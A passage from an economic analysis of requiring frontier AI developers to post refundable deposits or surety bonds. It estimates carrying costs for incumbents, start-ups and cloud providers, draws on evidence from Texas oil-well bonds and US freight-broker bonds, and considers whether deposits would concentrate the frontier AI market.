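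Even so, the deposit is smaller than the uncertainty about prices. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports a second bank's estimate for the same rack, which differs from the first by $1.3 million. That difference is more than three times a 5% deposit on the whole rack.

Bernstein also expects Nvidia to pass higher memory prices on to its customers. If Nvidia treated a deposit like any other cost, it might add a margin to it. Epoch estimates that an extra $1,000 of memory would raise a chip's price by about $4,000 if Nvidia kept its usual gross margin of 75%. With the same markup, a $2,000 deposit would add $8,000 to the price, of which the buyer could get back only $2,000. Buyers would object, and a regulator could prevent the markup by making manufacturers list the deposit separately on the invoice.

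### What training costs

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The figure covers energy and the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, so it is much lower than the price of the cluster.

The result is similar for a start-up that rents chips for a run at the 10^26 threshold. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. At those prices, 32,000 chips for three months cost between $106 million and $212 million. A flat $200 million deposit per run could therefore be as large as the start-up's bill for the run itself.

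The deposit is smaller relative to a developer's whole research computing budget, which also covers the experiments that come before the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If the same range applied to a developer whose final run cost $160 million, its research computing would cost $700 million to $1.7 billion in total. The deposit would increase the cash it needs by 12% to 28%.

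A flat deposit of $200 million would be about as much as some smaller developers spend on research computing in a year. MiniMax spent $141 million, and Z.ai spent $216 million.

At the other extreme, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, it spends $200 million in less than two days. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year went on training, research and internal use.

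Fast growth makes a deposit per chip harder on a company's cash flow. Epoch finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling every year. For as long as a developer's chip purchases grew that fast, the refunds on its older chips would cover less than 7% of each year's new deposits.

### What different firms pay to borrow

Large cloud companies can borrow at rates not much higher than the US government's. Microsoft's five-year bonds, issued in late October 2026, paid about 5.2%, or 0.45 percentage points more than the government pays. India Infoline's *Microsoft Raises $25 Billion in Bond Sale, Its First Since 2017* (2026) lists rates from 4.85% to 6.35% for all the fixed-rate bonds in the sale, depending on their length. Meta's 5.85% is well above the 4.2% it paid on five-year bonds sold a year earlier, according to Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025). That rise alone increases the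 carrying cost of the $200 million deposit from $23 million to $31 million.

Large cloud companies don't always borrow at low rates. Oracle, which has a weaker credit rating, had to pay between 7.0% and 8.65%, according to *Oracle-Anleihen und Alphabet-Anleihe* (2026). CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, had earlier bonds at 8.5% to 9.75%, according to its announcement of a new one (CoreWeave, 2026). Investors accept only 2.875% on the new bond because they can exchange it for shares if the share price rises, so the rate doesn't include everything CoreWeave gives up.

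Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows what investors charge to lend against a frontier developer's promises. A company set up for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy chips made for Google and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The chip company Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part but asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee.

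| Borrower | Rate | Carrying cost of $200 million, no interest | With 4.75% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5.2% | $28 million | $2 million |
| Meta | 5.85% | $31 million | $6 million |
| Oracle, lowest rate | 7.0% | $36 million | $12 million |
| Anthropic's chip leases, no guarantee | 8.5% | $42 million | $19 million |
| CoreWeave | 8.5% to 9.75% | $42 million to $47 million | $19 million to $24 million |
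| Start-up funded by shareholders | 25% (illustrative) | $92 million | $75 million |

These are interest rates on debt, and shareholders expect higher returns than lenders do, so a company's overall cost of capital is higher. But a deposit is much safer than an AI project, because a developer that obeys the rules will almost certainly get it back. If a firm has plenty of idle cash, the relevant rate is whatever that cash would otherwise earn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. A $200 million deposit is 0.15% of that, and would cost the company almost nothing if the deposit earned the same interest as government bonds.

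The start-up's 25% rate is the least certain number in the table, and it matters most for comparing entrants with incumbents. At 15%, the carrying cost would be $66 million instead of $92 million. At 25%, a start-up pays only about three times as much as Meta if the deposit earns no interest, but almost 13 times as much if it does, because interest nearly eliminates Meta's cost.

### When a firm can't raise the money at all

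The formula works only if a developer can always get the cash by paying enough. Lenders often turn a risky borrower away instead of charging a higher rate, partly because the borrowers willing to pay very high rates tend to be the most likely to default. A start-up that can't raise another $200 million has to train on a smaller scale or not at all, so the $92 million cost doesn't apply to it.

Investors disagree about how often this happens in AI. After Microsoft's bond sale drew orders for 4.6 times the amount on offer, one portfolio manager told Bloomberg that the market "remains open for issuance, but not for everybody" (Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia, *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle*). The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in building AI data centres. Epoch disagrees, at least for the near term, because investors lent nearly $50 billion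 for Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it when the company's annualised revenue was still about $9 billion.

Epoch's example is good evidence about established developers but much weaker evidence about entrants. Anthropic already had billions in revenue, and Broadcom and Google guaranteed payments because they profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips. A start-up with no product lacks that revenue and usually has no guarantor.

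A 5% deposit would do little harm even to a firm with a fixed budget, if it could choose how many chips to buy. Suppose a start-up has $1.28 billion, enough for 32,000 chips at $40,000 each. With the deposit, each chip costs $42,000 at first, so the start-up can buy only about 30,500, and a training run that would have taken 92 days takes 97. If the start-up instead had to pay a flat deposit of $200 million per run, it would have $1.08 billion left, enough for 27,000 chips, and the run would take 109 days.

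Lenders would also treat the two kinds of deposit differently. Under Jones's scheme, the right to the refunds moves with the chip, so a lender that repossesses the chip also gets the remaining refunds. That should make it fairly easy to borrow for the chip and the deposit together. With a per-run deposit, the refund belongs to the developer. The developer could sign it over to a lender, but the lender would lose the money if the developer broke a rule, and it has no simple way to predict whether the developer will do so.

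### Who pays when the developer rents

A cloud company that owns the chips gets the refunds, so it needs to recover only the carrying cost from its customers. If its cost of capital is 9%, a $2,000 deposit costs it $444 per chip, which it can recover by charging $114 a year for five years. If customers rent the chip 70% of the time, the charge is slightly less than two cents an hour, or about 1% of the rent that Denain and Wu assume.

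For the three-month run on 32,000 chips, the customer's bill would rise by about $1.3 million. Renting also spares a start-up from financing deposits with its own expensive capital. Each deposit would cost the start-up $924 if it bought the chips, but as a customer it pays for a deposit that the cloud company financed at 9%.

The cloud company might not be able to pass the cost on immediately. When chips are scarce, rents depend on what customers will pay, and a deposit on chips the company already owns doesn't change that. In September 2026 CoreWeave was signing short contracts at about $40 million a year per megawatt of computing power, and prices had risen since June, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Lands Higher-Priced AI Compute Deals*. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt needs about $30 million of computing hardware. A 5% deposit on that hardware would cost CoreWeave roughly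 $86,000 a year, or 0.2% of the rent.

Over time, a deposit would make new chips slightly less profitable, so cloud companies would buy slightly fewer of them and rents would rise. Customers would then bear most of the cost. The increase would probably be too small to notice among other changes in rents.

Making cloud companies liable for what their customers do would be much more expensive. A cloud company with $64 million of deposits at risk on the 32,000 chips would probably ask a start-up for the same amount in cash. Tying up that cash for 15 months would cost a start-up with a 25% cost of capital nearly $16 million, about 12 times the increase in its rent. Small developers would therefore pay least if the cloud company lost its deposits only for its own failures.

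### What a surety bond would cost

No law requires AI developers to buy surety bonds, so the premium has no market price. The closest available price is for Broadcom's guarantee. Epoch treats the gap between 8.5% and 5.75%, or 2.75 percentage points a year, as an upper bound on the guarantee's value to investors, because the guaranteed investors also get their money back first.

A surety might charge more than Broadcom's guarantee was worth, because Broadcom can fall back on the chips if Anthropic stops paying and has a commercial interest in the deal. A surety would have neither advantage. But it might charge less if it considered a violation much less likely than a default.

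Suppose the premium is 2.75% a year, payable in advance, and the bond shrinks each year by a fifth of its original amount, like Jones's deposit. For a $200 million bond, the premium starts at $5.5 million and falls to $1.1 million in the fifth year. The present value of these premiums is about $15 million for a developer with an 8% cost of capital and $13 million for one at 25%. A cash deposit without interest would cost the first developer $40 million and the second $92 million.

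A bond costs less than a deposit without interest if its premium is below r/(1 + r), which is 7.4% for the incumbent and 20% for the start-up. The start-up could therefore save money with a bond even if the surety charged it several times the incumbent's premium. For the incumbent, a deposit that earns 4.75% interest costs $16 million, only slightly more than the bond.

Collateral can remove most of this saving. A surety that pays the regulator will demand the money back from the developer, and it will worry that a start-up won't have it. If it asks the start-up for half of the bond's value in cash and pays no interest on it, the total cost rises from $13 million to $59 million. If it asks for the full value, the cost is $105 million, more than a deposit would have cost, because the start-up would pay a premium as well as putting up all the money behind the guarantee.

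Sureties would probably ask for the most collateral from the firms that can least afford to tie up cash. An entrant might do better with a guarantor that gains from its success, such as a chip supplier, but the entrant might have to give up some ownership or independence in return. For example, when Google guaranteed rent payments at Lake Mariner, one of the data centre projects for Anthropic, it received rights to buy shares in the site's developer.

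### How large is 5%?

A 5% deposit is small compared with the other costs of entering frontier AI. In Epoch AI's model, a data centre with one gigawatt of computing power requires about $38 billion upfront and costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. A 5% deposit on $30 billion of hardware would be $1.5 billion. At 8%, its carrying cost would be equivalent to about $76 million a year, or 0.9% of the yearly cost of the data centre. The lifespan of the servers has a far larger effect. Epoch calculates that the yearly cost would be $13 billion if they lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

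Chips are also only part of an entrant's costs. In an earlier study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs. Adding 1% or 2% to the price of chips therefore raises the total cost by a smaller percentage.

The table shows how the burden grows with the size of the deposit, assuming the deposit earns no interest. The last two columns are for a firm with a fixed budget that must buy fewer chips to pay the deposit.

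| Deposit as a share of chip price | Carrying cost at 8% | Carrying cost at 25% | Reduction in chips | Length of a 92-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% of chip price | 2.3% | 5% | 97 days |
| 20% | 4.0% | 9.2% | 17% | 110 days |
| 50% | 10% | 23% | 33% | 138 days |
| 100% | 20% | 46% | 50% | 184 days |
| 250% | 50% | 116% | 71% | 322 days |

A deposit starts to look like a serious burden for an entrant at about 20% of the chips' price, though there is no sharp line. Carrying a deposit of that size would cost the entrant around 9% of the chips' price. Epoch estimates that a GB300 costs 10% to 20% more than a GB200, so the entrant would pay nearly as much to carry the deposit as its competitors pay extra for a better chip. For an incumbent with an 8% cost of capital, the carrying cost reaches around 9% only when the deposit is about 46% of the price.

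The last row shows the $10 billion deposit that would deter a violation worth $5 billion if the regulator caught half of all violations. Tying up that much money for five years would cost a start-up with a 25% cost of capital more than its chips did.

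## Have deposits and bonds kept small firms out of other industries?

The best evidence on how many firms would give up rather than pay comes from industries in which a government suddenly demanded much more financial assurance from firms that were already operating. Calculations of carrying cost can't show this. In the two American cases with usable figures, Texas oil and gas producers in 2002 and freight brokers in 2013, many small firms left within a year. How much this matters depends on whether the firms that left were risky or just poor, and only the Texas evidence helps to answer that.

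### The Texas bond

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, because an open well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging costs money and brings in no revenue, so a firm with few other assets may go bankrupt or disappear instead. This is an example of the judgment-proof problem, and it leaves the state with an "orphan" well.

In 2001 the Texas legislature required every oil and gas well operator to provide financial assurance through a surety bond, a letter of credit or cash. According to *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003), an analysis the House Research Organization wrote for Texas legislators, operators could post $2 for each foot of well depth or choose a single blanket bond, which came in three sizes. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the industry, lists the same three sizes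 in its *P-5 Financial Assurance Instructions*.

| Wells operated | Blanket bond | Bond per well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | $25,000 | $2,500 to $25,000 |
| 11 to 99 | $50,000 | about $500 to $4,500 |
| 100 or more | $250,000 | $2,500 or less |

In his *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, the economist Judson Boomhower puts the average cost of plugging a Texas well and cleaning up the site at $14,300. A blanket bond more than covered this for an operator with one well, but came to only $250 a well for an operator with 1,000.

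A fifth of the firms had yearly revenue below about $27,000, so even the smallest blanket bond was roughly a year's revenue for them. Under the options due to apply from September 2004, an operator that didn't have that much cash could instead pay a nonrefundable fee of 12.5% of the bond each year. On a $25,000 bond the fee is $3,125, or about 12% of revenue for a firm that takes in $27,000 a year.

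### How many firms left

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares bonded and unbonded firms in Texas in the same month, when both faced the same oil price. This was possible because each operator had to post the bond at its first annual licence renewal from March 2002 onwards, so a firm that renewed in March needed one 11 months before a firm that renewed in February. The renewal month depended on when a firm first registered, and firms couldn't choose it. Firms with different renewal months had similar output and numbers of leases before the bond was required.

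He used this comparison to measure the effect on output. For exits, he found that the rate jumped by about 5 percentage points, from a base of around 10%, when the rollout began. A national shock could in principle have caused the jump, so he also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such rollout, and estimated a rise of 7.5 points.

The table shows the share of firms that left in each year, among those already producing before 1997. Years run from March to February.

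| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bond takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

One in six of the smallest firms had left the year before, so the bond does not explain all of the 28%. The share leaving rose by about 12 points among the smallest fifth of firms and hardly at all among the largest.

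Exits then dropped below their earlier level and stayed there, which suggests that the bond partly brought forward departures that would have happened anyway. If the smallest firms had kept leaving at their average rate for 1998 to 2001, 53% would have remained after five years, compared with the 52% implied by the actual rates. Oil prices rose strongly in those years and must have kept some marginal firms in business, so the bond may still have had a lasting effect, but the jump in exits in 2002 overstates the permanent loss of firms.

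### What happened to the wells

Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms when the bond came due. Licence renewals in the surrounding years had no measurable effect, so the paperwork didn't cause the drop. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that production may have cost society more than it was worth.

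The production moved through lease sales. Excluding transfers between related companies, 9.0% of the leases held by the smallest three fifths of firms changed operator in a normal year, compared with 15.6% in the year of the bond. For their high-quality leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Small firms' sales clustered in the month the bond fell due and the two months before it. The largest fifth of firms sold no more than usual.

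The environmental results were large. Small firms that left the industry abandoned about 0.09 wells for every lease they had operated before the bond, and about 0.03 after it. The total number of wells orphaned by departing firms fell from around 16 a month to 3. Boomhower estimates the damage from one orphan well at about $120,000, so 13 fewer a month would prevent roughly $19 million in damage a year. But over nine tenths of that estimate is the risk to groundwater, and he warns that it depends on many strong assumptions.

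Violations of the rules on water protection and plugging fell by about 23%, measured from the law's passage in June 2001. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes a noticeable drop among small drillers and no meaningful change among large ones. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% in the comparison with Louisiana. Half the blowout records lack the identifier needed to match them reliably to a firm, so it isn't clear that small firms were responsible for that drop.

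### What Texas doesn't reveal about entry

All these figures describe firms that were already in the industry. Boomhower charts the number of new firms each month but doesn't estimate how the bond changed it. That would be hard to do with his method, which compares firms with different renewal months, because a firm that hasn't entered has no renewal month. A simple comparison of entry before and after 2002 would mix the effect of the bond with that of the oil price.

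The effect of bonds on exit is a poor guide to their effect on entry, which could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because a working operator has already paid for its wells and can use their income to pay for a bond, so it may stay where a newcomer would never have started. It could be smaller because a newcomer knows about the bond in advance and can include it in the money it raises, whereas Texas operators had to find theirs at short notice.

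### Were they risky, or just poor?

The small Texas firms were riskier as a group. Among firms that left before the bond requirement, small ones had abandoned about five times as many wells per lease as large ones. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market altogether. One would expect this if bond sellers charged more to firms with bad records.

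The industry described the bond's effects differently at the time. Oil & Gas Journal's *TIPRO, TRC at odds over independents' bond requirements* reports complaints from TIPRO, a trade association of independent producers. TIPRO supported the bond but wanted the three-year phase-in that it said legislators had intended. It argued that sureties couldn't handle so many customers at once, so producers had to tie up hundreds of millions of dollars in letters of credit and in bonds that required collateral. It said some operators with good environmental records were close to going out of business.

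Tony Garza, one of the state's three railroad commissioners, was less sympathetic. Of 7,161 active operators, 116 had applied in July for an exemption meant for firms with good records. Those 116 produced 0.14% of the state's oil and 0.03% of its gas. Garza expected three quarters of the applications to lapse, mostly because the applicants would get a bond or letter of credit instead. He added that many low-producing operators would never earn enough from their wells to pay for plugging them.

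The exemption was meant to distinguish operators who were short of money from those who were risky. An operator that had obeyed the pollution rules but couldn't get a bond at a reasonable price could pay $1,000 a year instead. In 2003, supporters of a bill to widen the exemption complained that only a handful of firms had managed to use it because of bureaucratic obstacles. Opponents replied that the payment wouldn't cover even a quarter of the cost of plugging one well.

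Apart from the amount, the opponents were right that an operator can have a clean record until its last well runs dry and it can't afford to plug it. The bond is meant to ensure that firms pay for plugging, and the main reason they don't is that they lack the money. So in this industry the poor firms were largely the risky ones, even when they had done nothing wrong. Some of the firms that left would no doubt have plugged their wells, but Boomhower's results are averages and don't show how many.

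The price of a bond might help tell the two groups apart. In an interview for Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, the economist Sarah Armitage notes that small firms often pay more for financial assurance. If they pay more because they are more likely to go bankrupt, the price reflects a real cost, and a firm that can't afford it arguably shouldn't be operating the well. If they pay more because lenders can't tell good small firms from bad ones, the requirement also shuts out some good ones. Armitage says it is an open question how much each explanation contributes.

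### Wells passed to weaker firms

In 2002 the bond pushed wells from small firms towards larger ones, although wells usually move in the opposite direction. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas and found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to change hands and to end up with lower-revenue firms.

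Excluding internal reorganisations and large mergers, about 8% of wells get a new operator in a typical year, or one transfer every 13 years for the average well. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized firms* (2026) puts the total at 20,000 to 30,000 transfers a year in the four states.

Small firms may buy old wells because their low overheads let them run the wells profitably after a big company has lost interest. They may also buy them because they can go bankrupt instead of paying for plugging, which makes a well worth more to them than to a seller that would have to pay. Armitage and colleagues find signs of both. Wells sold to small firms are more likely to keep producing, though at lower volumes. But among wells that have stopped producing, those that changed hands are 5 percentage points less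 likely to have been plugged five years later.

The size of the buyer also matters. A chart in NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) compares other wells with those that large firms kept. Wells that large firms sold to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged, and wells that passed from one small firm to another were about 13 points less likely. Wells that small firms kept were only about 4 points less likely. Weak owners therefore explain part of the problem, and something about the sale seems to explain more.

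The researchers controlled for age, depth, past production and other features of each well, but companies choose which wells to sell. Buyers might get wells that are harder to plug for reasons the data don't record. Armitage says the analysis doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of a transfer, although several comparisons point in the same direction.

All four states require some financial assurance, but the bonds were usually too small to stop these transfers. NBER gives typical plugging costs of $20,000 to $180,000 a well, while Armitage discusses an illustrative bond of $5,000 to $10,000 for a well that costs $50,000 to plug. In *Rural Westerners Condemn BLM's Rollback of 2024 Bonding Rates* (2026), WORC, which campaigns for higher bonds, complains that the federal government has cut its requirements back to their earlier level.

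The number of orphan wells in Texas fell from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010, according to the law firm GDHM, partly because the state was plugging them itself. By August 2015 it had risen to 9,715. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that nearly 8,900 of the state's more than 150,000 inactive wells have no established owner. The bond made departing firms much less likely to abandon wells, but it didn't end abandonment.

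As a remedy, several states are considering requiring a bigger bond whenever a well changes hands. If the buyer has to post the full cost of plugging, the seller gains nothing by choosing a buyer that might go bankrupt. The same reasoning applies to a developer that might hire a poorly funded firm for a risky training run. A deposit based on the run, and not reduced for small firms, removes most of the advantage of hiring such a firm. It also gives small firms no relief. A regulator that instead charged them less would have to check whether they were acting for larger developers.

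### Freight brokers

A freight broker finds a trucking company to carry a customer's goods. The customer typically pays the broker, who then pays the trucker, so a broker that fails or cheats can leave truckers unpaid. US brokers have to hold a surety bond or trust fund to cover such debts. In October 2013, the amount required by Congress rose from $10,000 to $75,000, both for brokers and for freight forwarders, another kind of middleman. That December, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) began to cancel the licences of firms without the new bond.

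The FMCSA published its counts in *Registration and Financial Security Requirements for Brokers of Property and Freight Forwarders* (2015), when it refused a small brokers' association's request to exempt the whole industry.

| | September 2013 | December 2013 | December 2014 | Change over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers | 21,375 | 13,839 | 15,471 | −28% |
| Freight forwarders | 2,351 | 925 | 1,208 | −49% |

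These drops are much steeper than the one in Texas, but they measure licences rather than working businesses. DAT, which runs an online market for truckloads, described many of the brokers that lost their licences as "casual" brokers for whom brokering was never a major source of income, and noted that loads on its market were at a record for the season (DAT 2013). In SCDigest's *New Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Rules Dramatically Paring Back Number of Freight Brokerage Firms* (2013), a former trucking executive suggested that many had kept a licence only because it cost so little. He expected many of the active brokers to become agents of larger ones, which would handle the bond and the paperwork for 7% to 8% of the takings.

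DAT also sold bonds to brokers, so it had a reason to play down the harm. The Transportation Intermediaries Association, a trade group that supported the increase, likewise blamed an out-of-date register for much of the fall, according to Overdrive's *Another take on broker bond increase*. It gave stronger evidence in CCJ's *Thousands of brokers lose authority but is it due to bond increase*, reporting minimal effects on its membership, 70% of which had yearly revenue below $2 million. But a firm that pays to join a trade association is probably more serious than the average licence holder. The rival association, which sought the exemption, had predicted that up to 75% of brokers might have to close, but the largest drop in the official count was 35%.

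The recovery in 2014 comes closest to being evidence on entry in either industry. The number of brokers rose by 1,632 in a year, so at least that many firms obtained a licence after the higher bond took effect. DAT counted about 2,000 new brokers in 2013, most of whom would have registered under the old bond. The official count doesn't separate new brokers from those that had lost a licence and returned, and the increase is net of firms that left during 2014. Still, the sevenfold increase in the bond didn't stop entry.

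Most brokers bought a bond for a yearly premium, so they didn't need $75,000 in cash. FMCSA's *Amendments to Implement Certain Provisions of the Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act* (2013) put the cost of the new requirement at $15.9 million a year. That averages about $670 for each broker and forwarder registered that September, but premiums varied widely. Werner Enterprises, a large trucking company, told the FMCSA that its premium rose from $77 to $338. Sue Cuthbertson, a broker who could barely stay in business before the change, said hers rose from $900 to $3,500. She paid about ten times as much as Werner for the same cover, 4.7% of the bond compared with 0.45%.

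Werner argued that brokers facing high premiums may be the ones truckers need protection from. That is plausible, since a surety looks at a customer's finances before setting a price. But another broker reported that a surety cut its quote from $3,500 to $1,300 after the broker shopped around. The broker's risk can't have changed much in the meantime, so at least some of what small firms paid reflected their bargaining position or the surety's ignorance.

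Nobody seems to have checked whether the brokers that left had a worse record of paying truckers than those that stayed. The old $10,000 bond was certainly too small. A trucking association's study, which the FMCSA cites second-hand, found that it satisfied only 13% of truckers' claims against brokers. Some brokers therefore owed far more than $10,000, but they weren't necessarily the ones that left. Many of the firms that left did little or no business, so they can't have been cheating many truckers. In this industry, the larger bond may mostly have removed firms that posed little risk and did little business.

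The bond may even have helped some small brokers. A truckers' association argued that its members would accept loads from brokers they didn't know if a bond guaranteed payment. The guarantee helps new brokers most, because established ones already have a reputation. A deposit could similarly help an unknown AI developer rent thousands of chips, but only if the cloud company worries about broken rules as much as truckers worry about unpaid bills.

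Some brokers may have avoided the bond without leaving the industry. The Small Business in Transportation Coalition (2019) told the FMCSA that formerly licensed brokers were working illegally as "dispatchers". The coalition was campaigning against the bond and gave no count. Still, a firm missing from the register hasn't necessarily stopped doing the work. The bond has stayed at $75,000. According to FleetOwner's *FMCSA publishes final rule on broker financial responsibility* (2023), regulators have since concentrated on making sure that the money behind it is readily available.

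### How frontier AI differs

Texas had 7,161 active operators, so an extra 5% leaving meant about 360 firms, and there were plenty of others to buy their wells. Only a handful of firms train frontier models, so a deposit that deterred a single entrant could affect the industry more than all the Texas departures affected theirs. The effect would also be much harder to measure. Boomhower could detect a 5% drop in output because he had thousands of firms with staggered deadlines. With five developers and one new applicant every year or two, nobody could tell whether a firm had stayed out because of the deposit or for other reasons.

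Texas regulators also knew what obligation the bonds secured. Every well eventually needs plugging, the cost is roughly known, and an inspector can see whether the operator has done it. There are no comparable cost figures for the damage an AI model might cause. A deposit that enforces registration or a named safety test avoids part of this difficulty, but its size depends on how much a firm would gain by not complying and how likely it is to be caught, and regulators can't look up either figure.

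A firm's lack of money is probably less closely linked to risk in AI than it was among Texas well operators. Plugging one well at $14,300 would have taken more than half a year's revenue from the smallest operators, so a firm that couldn't afford a bond often couldn't afford to obey the law either. A developer that can pay more than $100 million to rent chips for a training run can also pay for a $10 million safety test. Its failure to raise another $200 million for a deposit would be weak evidence of whether it would run the test. Excluding it would therefore prevent fewer violations, on average, than excluding a Texas operator that couldn't get a bond.

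In Texas the small firms also caused more than their share of the damage. There is no similar record for AI developers. Small ones may cut corners to catch up, but the richest companies carry out the largest training runs, and a deposit is least likely to drive them out. Shifting AI training to bigger firms might therefore not bring the improvement that Texas got from moving wells to bigger firms.

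Entrants to frontier AI have access to much more money than small Texas operators did. Those operators relied on income from their wells, and the smallest blanket bond was worth about a year of that revenue. A start-up that spends $1.28 billion on 32,000 chips has raised most of that from investors. A 5% deposit would add $64 million, which is a lighter burden than the bond was for the smallest Texas firms. A flat deposit of $200 million would be 16% of the same budget and would be due before the start-up had a product to sell.

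Investors, however, decide whom to fund mainly by expected profit, so their willingness to pay for a deposit doesn't show that a developer is safe. A surety could in principle judge safety, as bond sellers in Texas seem to have done by looking at each operator's history. But a new AI developer has no history of training runs. Until it has one, a surety would have to rely largely on how much money the firm has, and would offer the best terms to rich developers whether or not they were careful.

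## Would a deposit concentrate frontier AI among a few developers?

A few companies already dominate frontier AI, so a deposit would increase concentration only if it stopped other firms from catching up. A flat deposit of $200 million might do that, because it equals at least a sixth of what most new labs have raised, but a deposit of 5% of the value of a developer's chips probably wouldn't.

### Who is at the frontier

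In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In May 2026, Epoch AI scored these companies' best models at 156 to 159 on its capabilities index, and Meta's best at 155. The top open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at nearly 152. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

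Moonshot has since released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reports that it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose own page, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, ranks it fourth with 55 points. It was still 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models in December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*.

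The lag looks longer on some tests. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was four to seven months behind in hacking skills. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Public scores may therefore overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

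### Firms founded since 2023

At least three firms founded in 2023 have reached the frontier or come close. Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that Elon Musk's xAI had one of the top three models within 17 months, which they take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. The other two, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are Chinese and got close with far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took less than a hundredth as much computation to train as xAI's Grok 4, which came out five months earlier and scored only one point higher. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

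More recent entrants have raised a lot of money and released little. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 research labs founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had a commercial product. If the newsletter *Anthropic's $81.3B IPO* (Dominguez and Tottman, 2026) is right, Anthropic's share offering alone was worth $81.3 billion, about three and a half times what the 29 labs had raised.

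Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, according to Seetharaman's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (2026). The lab has no product and says the money will let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

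Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has released models but has not caught up with the leading developers. Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) reports that the lab admitted its first model, Inkling, was not the best available. According to ANI's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the lab's November 2026 model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31 on the index where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, although a larger version might do better. Investors don't seem discouraged. The lab was valued at $12 billion in July 2025, and The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported funding talks in September 2026 at a valuation of at least $40 billion.

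Several younger labs have raised about $1 billion at a time. Mirendil raised that much five months after a $200 million round, according to Rojas's *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (2026). Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train models on much less data, did so nine months after launching with $180 million, according to UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation*. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports about $1 billion for AMI Labs, the project of former Meta AI scientist Yann LeCun. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* lists $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, founded by former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded, raised the most, $16.2 billion, and had no product as of May 2026, according to the blog post *The Virgin Unicorns*.

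### Why the market favours large firms

Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap. Suppose that research and training cost a developer $1 billion a year and serving each customer costs another $50. A developer with 100 million customers spends $60 on each. One with 10 million customers spends $150 on each, so it can't match the larger firm's prices without losing money.

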